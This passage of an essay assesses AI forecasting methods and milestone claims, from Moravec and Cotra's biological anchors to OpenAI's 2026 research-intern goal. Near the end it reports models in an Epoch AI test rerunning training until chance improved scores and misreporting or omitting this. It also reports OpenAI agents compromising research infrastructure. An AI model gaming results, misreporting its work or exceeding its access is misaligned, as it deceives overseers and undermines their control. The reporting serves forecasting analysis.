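Moravec cited the history of AI research as evidence of a link between hardware and ability. From 1960 to 1990, researchers worked with roughly the same computing power because their budgets shrank as computers improved, and progress was slow. After 1990 the computing power available to them grew, and programs became able to read text and recognise speech. The timing suggests a link, but the programs were also improving for other reasons.

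Moravec accurately predicted how AI companies would work. He expected powerful computers "at the factory" to learn from large sets of examples, and the makers to copy the results into many cheaper machines. But in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec 1998), he proposed developing robots in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. In practice, programs learned to write essays and computer code well before robots could do most household chores.

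### Kurzweil's separate claims about hardware and the brain

In a 1999 book, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He predicted that a $4,000 computer would reach this speed by 2019.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2019 did not come true. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared it with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion operations a second, roughly 1/1,800 of the predicted speed. Graphics cards offered better value, but even in 2025 the same sum, adjusted for inflation, would have bought only about a fiftieth of the predicted speed in standard 32-bit arithmetic. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows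 the gap considerably.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil called computing power "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to learn "the software of intelligence" by reverse-engineering the brain (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he expected them to finish by 2029 and use what they learned to build AI. When O'Keefe asked him how soon anyone could build a functioning artificial brain, he replied that he had "consistently said 2029" (*Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, 2013).

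Three years before the deadline, nobody has reverse-engineered even a worm's brain well enough to reproduce what an individual worm has learned. Kurzweil's other prediction, human-level AI by 2029, which he repeated in a 2024 book, is much more plausible. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will deserve credit for the date but not for his explanation of where the software would come from.

Kurzweil's wider record is also mixed. Armstrong and his co-authors asked volunteers to check the predictions in the 1999 book and found them surprisingly good, but they found Kurzweil's assessment of his own record very inaccurate.

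### Cotra's biological anchors

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, released a draft report that used what she called biological anchors. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a program as capable as a person, whereas Cotra estimated the computation needed to train one. Training means adjusting a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a huge set of examples.

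She wanted to know when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains in detail, has four main steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a brain performs each second. Cotra's central figure was $10^{15}$.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable model with the methods of 2020.
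3. Project how fast computing will get cheaper, how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, and how fast budgets will grow.
4. Find the year in which the largest budget buys enough computation.

A small example with round numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a model performs $10^{16}$ operations for every second's worth of experience, ten times as many as a brain. It needs $3 \times 10^{14}$ training examples, and each covers 10,000 seconds of experience, or almost three hours. Training then takes

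$$10^{16} \times 10^4 \times 3 \times 10^{14} = 3 \times 10^{34} \text{ operations}$$

Now suppose that in 2025 the largest project has $1 billion, a dollar buys $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and better algorithms have made each operation four times as useful as in 2020. The project can afford the equivalent of $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations. It needs about 19 million times more, or 24 doublings. If budgets double every two years, and both prices and algorithms improve twofold every two and a half years, the project gains

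$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2.5} = 1.3 \text{ doublings a year}$$

and can afford the training run after about 18.6 years, around 2044. These inputs are close to Cotra's, but she also put limits on each trend. For example, a training budget could not exceed 1 per cent of the output of the world's largest economy.

She was most uncertain about the length of the examples, which she called the effective horizon. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a few seconds for predicting text and months for running a business. Because nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, she used six and gave each a weight.

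| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, with allowances for inefficiency | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 1,000 seconds per example | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
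| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, up to about 12 days per example | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, up to about 32 years per example | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The combined model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median was 2090 on conservative assumptions and 2040 on aggressive ones.

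In 2022 she brought her own median forward to 2040 and gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030, mainly because she required less of the model. She had imagined one that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. She also found that her figure for the computation a dollar bought in 2020 was almost ten times too low.

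### The trend that Cotra underestimated

Cotra's inputs are easier to score than her date, because there are now several years of data on them. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using an analysis by John Crox. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3.

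Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not work on it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image program was an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

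Changing only this input in the example above has a large effect.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Source | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's estimate | About 2044 |
| 1.7 times | The image study, without her adjustment | About 2039 |
| 3 times | Later data from Epoch AI | About 2032 |

Crox got a similar result with Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. Using the later data moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

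Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two numbers would have produced a date that looks reasonable today. But the correction uses data that nobody had in 2020, and it shows only that the model can be adjusted to produce the date people now expect, as it could be for many other dates. The corrected date can also only be checked against other forecasts, because no one has yet built AI that clearly meets Cotra's definition. In February 2026, most of the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and AI systems could complete tasks that take people several hours. By December, they often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. These developments make a median of 2050 look much too late, but they don't prove that it is.

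A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a faster trend for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had relied on the only suitable study available, and that most of her other inputs had turned out roughly right. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision reached an earlier date without changing that trend, so she had other ways to move the result. Nobody can rule out this bias, but there is no direct evidence of it.

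### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, a forecaster can graph the available computing power but knows very little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to make any predicted date worthless.

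Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation doesn't fill this gap, because brains and computers work so differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can recognise a face only by having huge numbers of neurons work at once. A computer chip can perform billions of steps in sequence. He imagined building a spreadsheet on a machine that takes only 100 steps a second. It might need a billion processors, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently require so much computation. In the same way, a skilled designer might build a mind that uses far fewer operations than a brain, while an unskilled one might need far more.

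Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. She accepted that AI might arrive by another route, but thought other routes would probably open up at about the time training a huge model became affordable, so her median could still be useful. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague who defended the report in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, called the method the best available but said its purpose was "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. On this reading, the report mainly shows that transformative AI is likely this century, which is easier to defend than a median of 2050 but much less useful for planning the next ten years.

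Alexander bases his defence on what happened next. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to overturn the calculation, but so far none has, and models have mostly kept improving in line with the computation that went into them. The anchors mattered less than critics feared, because removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. As in the 2008 roadmap, even a large error in an anchor changes the forecast date only a little. The anchors run from $10^{28}$ to $10^{41}$ operations, or 13 factors of ten. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, it would cross that range in under 13 years. At the slower pace of the worked example, it would take about 33.

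*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging several estimates helps only if each comes from a sound method. Nematodes (tiny worms) account for over 90 per cent of the evolution anchor, and their computation has no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent. The essay compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast allows for the return of Christ at one extreme and gifts of alien technology at the other. Few people would trust the middle of that forecast just because the extremes cancelled out.

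The essay also disputes how smooth progress has been. From about 2024, developers improved their models by letting them use more computation while answering a question. GPT-5 took perhaps two or three times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before it. Alexander considers this change too small to count as a new approach to AI.

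Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed a criticism of Cotra's forecast from another reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra assumed that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons of artificial kidneys with real ones and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2020.

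Yudkowsky was right that one poorly known quantity could make the forecast date badly wrong, and right to expect AI well before 2050. But most of the error came from misjudging how fast algorithms improve, which researchers can measure, and it had little to do with his objection to comparing brains with computers.

### Ability without understanding

The projects that tried to copy a brain needed to know its wiring, the strengths of its synapses and the rules by which they change. Moravec and Cotra mainly needed one number, and a rough estimate was enough. In the worked example, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. But a model of the worm may not work at all, even on a very fast computer, if its builders don't know which synapses excite and which inhibit.

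An AI forecast could manage with so little information because training supplies the rest. A language model starts with random parameters. A program gives it some text, has it predict the next word, and measures its error $L$. The program then changes each parameter $w$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

$\partial L / \partial w$ is how steeply the error rises as $w$ increases, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the slope is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the program lowers $w$ by 0.02. It repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters this way, using trillions of words.

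Engineers choose a network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but they don't decide what each parameter will do. They also don't need a theory of how to translate French or write software. Networks learned to do both because that reduced the error. Researchers can still explain only parts of how a large network produces its answers.

Moravec had given a reason to expect something like this. The human genome contains a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections among 100 billion neurons, so learning must shape much of the brain. An engineer who wants the same abilities may need a good learning procedure more than a wiring diagram. In 1998 he could point only to modest examples of machine learning, such as programs that read handwriting. By the time Cotra published, the language model GPT-3 had shown that one training method could produce many abilities, which made her milestone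 look much more scaling-bound than his.

The success of training showed that AI did not have to wait for neuroscience, at least for language, mathematics and programming. Kurzweil had expected brain research to provide the software, and IARPA had hoped to get better algorithms from studying a mouse's cortex. Neuroscience contributed at the start, since artificial neurons are a simplified version of real ones, but engineers borrowed that idea decades before anyone had mapped a brain. Neuroscience may help again, for example by explaining how people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs.

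Training doesn't offer the same shortcut to brain emulation, because it rewards correct outputs whatever mechanism produces them.

Forecasters also need the brain less as a yardstick now, because they can measure AI directly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the length of the coding tasks that existing models can complete to estimate how much computation it will take to automate programming.

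## Which lessons carry over to forecasts of AI milestones

AI forecasters can test new models within days of release, whereas Markram's critics had no simulated human brain to test. AI forecasters therefore learn sooner when they are wrong, which is one reason to doubt that missed brain-simulation dates are a fair reference class for AI. But AI also has a long record of missed dates, and some AI milestones still depend on knowledge that nobody has.

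### AI's own early dates

The foundation Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether past hype should make people distrust current forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many old predictions to their sources and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing ever better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted date had become 16 years later in the space of eight years.

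Some of these researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. A better chess program therefore looked like a small step towards general intelligence, much as Blue Brain's column looked like a small piece of a working brain. But when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it could only play chess.

Muehlhauser also found that writers exaggerate some of the famous quotations. Simon did say in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that machines would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

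In the earliest survey, from 1972, 27 per cent of 67 computer scientists expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early, but by much less than the quotations suggest. John McCarthy gave a better answer in 1977, saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". A range that wide may accurately reflect the uncertainty when a milestone depends on understanding we don't yet have.

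More recent forecasters have missed their dates too. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 people with failed forecasts, 12 of whom made them between 2016 and 2025. Several had promised self-driving cars. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Later estimates of that share at major companies were around 25 to 30 per cent.

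The list includes only misses, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail. The misses also differ widely. Ortiz's *Recursive R&D Atlas* reports that by May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its products. That figure covers only one company, not the whole industry, but Amodei's forecast was much closer than that of Markram, who still had no complete simulation of a rat brain a decade after his deadline.

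### Forecasts that proved too slow

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small game-like worlds without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. Anyone who took the worm or rat brain simulations as a precedent would have expected slower progress over those eight months.

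The two scores also show why a resolution criterion has to specify the test setup, for example in a question about whether AI would "solve" ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. OpenAI had already found that two settings, one of which lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, raised an older model's score.

Even forecasts based on fast trends have been too slow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), it then went from 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours by May 2026. That is an 18-fold increase, or

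$$\log_2 \frac{720}{40} \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings}$$

At the old pace, this would have taken 29 months. OpenAI first released a version of o1, the 40-minute model, in September 2024, so it took at most 20 months.

Forecasters outside the laboratories have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments, reported in 2025 that AI had just crossed a biosecurity threshold that most experts did not expect before 2030. In an earlier tournament, subject experts gave probabilities of only 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, underestimated progress even more. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year.

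A laboratory's forecasts can also be too cautious. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Eleven months after that forecast, the company published an internal model's solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics and computer science.

Most of these surprises involved tasks where researchers can easily check an AI model's answers, either by computer or against an answer key. Training can therefore produce the ability before anyone understands it. Researchers who simulate brains can't check their simulations as easily, because checking them neuron by neuron takes new experiments on animals.

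Much of AI research also lacks an easy way to tell whether work has succeeded. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes most tests of AI agents for covering only tasks where success is easy to verify. The researchers, who doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade the results. In six days the agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results.

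Funding also differs. Few of the brain projects that missed their dates had the budget their leaders wanted, whereas the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would spend everything Dalrymple raised for his worm project in about 46 days. A lack of funds is therefore less likely to delay an AI milestone, and will be a weaker excuse if one is late.

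Missed brain-simulation dates are a poor guide to when a model will pass a test that a computer can score. They are a better guide to milestones that researchers need months to judge, or for which nobody has said what would count as success.

### Has OpenAI built a research intern?

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, announced that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements". By the post's definition, an intern "can carry out" clearly specified research work while people direct it, even if the same work would keep an experienced person busy for several days. The definition did not include a required success rate.

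OpenAI gave more detail in November, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

| Work given to agents | Completed without human help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October | 23% in March |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% in October | 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% from August to October | Not given |
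| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% from August to October | Not given |

The longest tasks in the table take one working day, whereas the definition of an intern mentions several. The definition allows for human direction, and in the six months before the September post, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI met its goal if "can" means that an agent sometimes succeeds with someone directing it, but was still some way from it in October if "can" means that a researcher could hand over three days' work and expect to get it back finished. Part of the rise since March may also reflect better choices about what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out.

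The March 2028 goal will require more than completing assigned tasks. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to come up with an idea, program it and test it.

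GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by adapting existing techniques. The figure was 35 per cent on a more generous measure that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this as fishing in its notes but mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. Two newer models that had probably already been exposed to the human method still failed to match it fully, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

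This was one test of one method. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff said in interviews that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but they credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI describes the 2028 system as one that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". If the company again supplies the definition with the announcement, outsiders will have nothing to score. A resolution criterion written now could combine Epoch AI's test with the one that used unpublished papers:

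1. An outside panel chooses 20 unpublished machine-learning papers. Each reports a measured improvement, and none could have been in the system's training data.
2. By 31 March 2028, OpenAI gives one system the research question and starting code of each paper, as much computing power as the paper's authors used, and no further help.
3. When the panel reruns the system's methods, at least 10 of the 20 achieve 80 per cent or more of the authors' improvement.
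4. The panel finds no misleading claim about results or novelty in at least 18 of the system's 20 reports.
5. If OpenAI doesn't submit a system, the answer is no.

The models in Epoch AI's test would have failed on the third and fourth points. The second point is stricter than OpenAI's wording, since "supervision" could include advice along the way, but without that restriction nobody could separate the system's work from its supervisor's. Using new papers also matters because, as Sarma and colleagues report, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

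The criterion omits a large part of a researcher's job, deciding what to work on, so a system could meet it and still need people to choose its questions. OpenAI classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks in six categories. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output in August.

The same problem arises with other companies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 31 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automating AI research by the end of 2027. DeepMind decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and when to report it, so the forecast is partly about how the company will judge its own work.

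### Detecting most model problems by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). At the time, researchers could trace how a model reached some of its answers, but nobody had a full account of any large model. A complete explanation therefore depended on understanding that researchers didn't yet have, as Amodei more or less acknowledged when he called for much more research.

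On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

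This resembles the Human Brain Project's change of course after 2015, when its new leaders gave up on a full replica and built tools people could use. But Amodei's goal was to detect problems, which may not require a complete explanation, so the change of priorities could even bring his goal closer. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, he has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss the date. If it means by the end of 2027, he could still meet it, although the team's 18 months run until mid-2028.

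The goal would still be hard to score, because nobody can say what "most" problems are without knowing how many a model has. Outsiders could get round this by planting hidden faults in some copies of a model and asking Anthropic's team to find them. The word "reliably" also requires a limit on false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If one model in a hundred is faulty, the share of flagged models that really are faulty is

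$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, so passing such a test would be necessary but not sufficient.

### Who benefits from which date

AI companies need to attract money and staff, and an early date for a powerful product helps with both. Warnings can help too. Fortune (2026) did not accuse Amodei of insincerity, but it called his long essay on AI's dangers partly a marketing message, because the safety measures he recommended also make Anthropic's products more reliable for businesses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down at about the time the company announced its research intern. His warning is more credible because a slowdown would hurt OpenAI,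 but it also promotes the technology to customers as extremely powerful.

Sarma and colleagues treat investors' spending as informative because investors lose money if they are wrong. However, an investor can also profit by selling before anyone knows whether a milestone will arrive, and has a reason to promote the milestone until the sale.

Sceptics have reputations to protect. The researchers behind the test with unpublished papers discuss how their well-known doubts about rapid progress could have biased them. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, has a commercial interest, because its customers would have less reason to pay if AI outperformed those forecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes, perhaps rightly, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when superforecasters expect AI to outperform them.

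Safety groups find it easier to raise money when danger seems close. They also depend on companies for evidence. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check a conclusion that suits both organisations.

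Panels of forecasters, who have no AI product to sell, give later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, superforecasters gave a median probability of 80 per cent that AI would ever outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a median date of 2047. That milestone is much broader than an automated AI researcher, so the 2047 date doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's 2028. The forecasters also estimated when a model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. For this narrower milestone, the median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public.

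The panels may again be underestimating the pace of progress. They also forecast the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours models had reached when the experts answered in the spring. That implies 1.2 doublings in about eight months, roughly METR's old pace of one doubling every seven months. Models had already beaten that pace on tasks they complete half the time. Others can guess which way a forecaster's stake in the outcome will push a forecast, but excessive caution is harder to correct for because nobody knows it is there until the results come in.

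### A procedure, with one worked example

The record of brain and AI forecasts suggests five steps for judging a dated milestone:

1. Split it into parts that could succeed or fail separately.
2. Label each part scaling-bound or understanding-bound, by looking for a small-scale precedent.
3. Choose a reference class for each part instead of one for the whole.
4. Fix the resolution criterion.
5. Discount the published date for the stake of whoever gave it.

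The first three steps might look like this when applied to OpenAI's 2028 goal, using the criterion set out earlier. The percentages illustrate the method and are not reliable estimates.

| Part | Label | Reference class | Illustrative chance, if the parts above it succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a whole project's engineering without help | Scaling-bound | METR's task lengths and the test with unpublished papers | 80% |
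| Inventing methods that match human ones in half the projects | Understanding-bound | Failed attempts in 2026, and abilities that arrived suddenly | 50% |
| Reporting the results honestly | Understanding-bound | Goals for explaining and controlling models | 60% |
| OpenAI still running the system and submitting it | Neither | Pauses in training and unreleased models | 85% |

The first row has the best data. In spring 2026 the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Reaching a 40-hour working week takes 4.7 more doublings, which would happen by early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or by about March 2028 if each takes just under five. This trend alone would suggest roughly even odds, but agents have already done all the engineering for two research projects, so a probability of 80 per cent is defensible.

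The 50 per cent in the second row is a compromise between two possible reference classes that disagree, and is hardly better than a guess. Four attempts have failed, two in Epoch AI's test and two with the unpublished papers, so Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a one in six chance of success. But models went from almost nothing to a full score on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months. Another apparent gap has narrowed too. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models are the first to improve substantially by playing a board game ten times.

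The last row is there because a working system might never take the test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in summer 2026 after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. A longer pause in early 2028 could make OpenAI miss the date.

Each percentage assumes that the parts above it have succeeded, because better models would probably help with several parts at once. Multiplying the four gives

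$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.85 \approx 20\%$$

The last step is to decide how much OpenAI's own date should change this probability. That depends on how much more likely the company would be to give that date if it were going to succeed than if it were not. Suppose it would give the date 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, because an ambitious date is useful either way. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the odds by a fifth and the probability from about 20 to 24 per cent. An equally informed person with nothing to gain might give the date 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. That ratio of 3 would raise the probability to about 43 per cent. Anyone who has already used OpenAI's internal figures to fill in the table should adjust less, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

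The result depends most on the second row, the chance of inventing good methods. Varying that chance from 20 to 80 per cent moves the result from 8 to 33 per cent, while raising the first row from 80 to 95 per cent moves it only from 20 to 24. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand their test, and the second row should change as soon as a model matches a human method it has never seen. Even one clear success would provide the small-scale precedent that is now missing, and the part would become scaling-bound.
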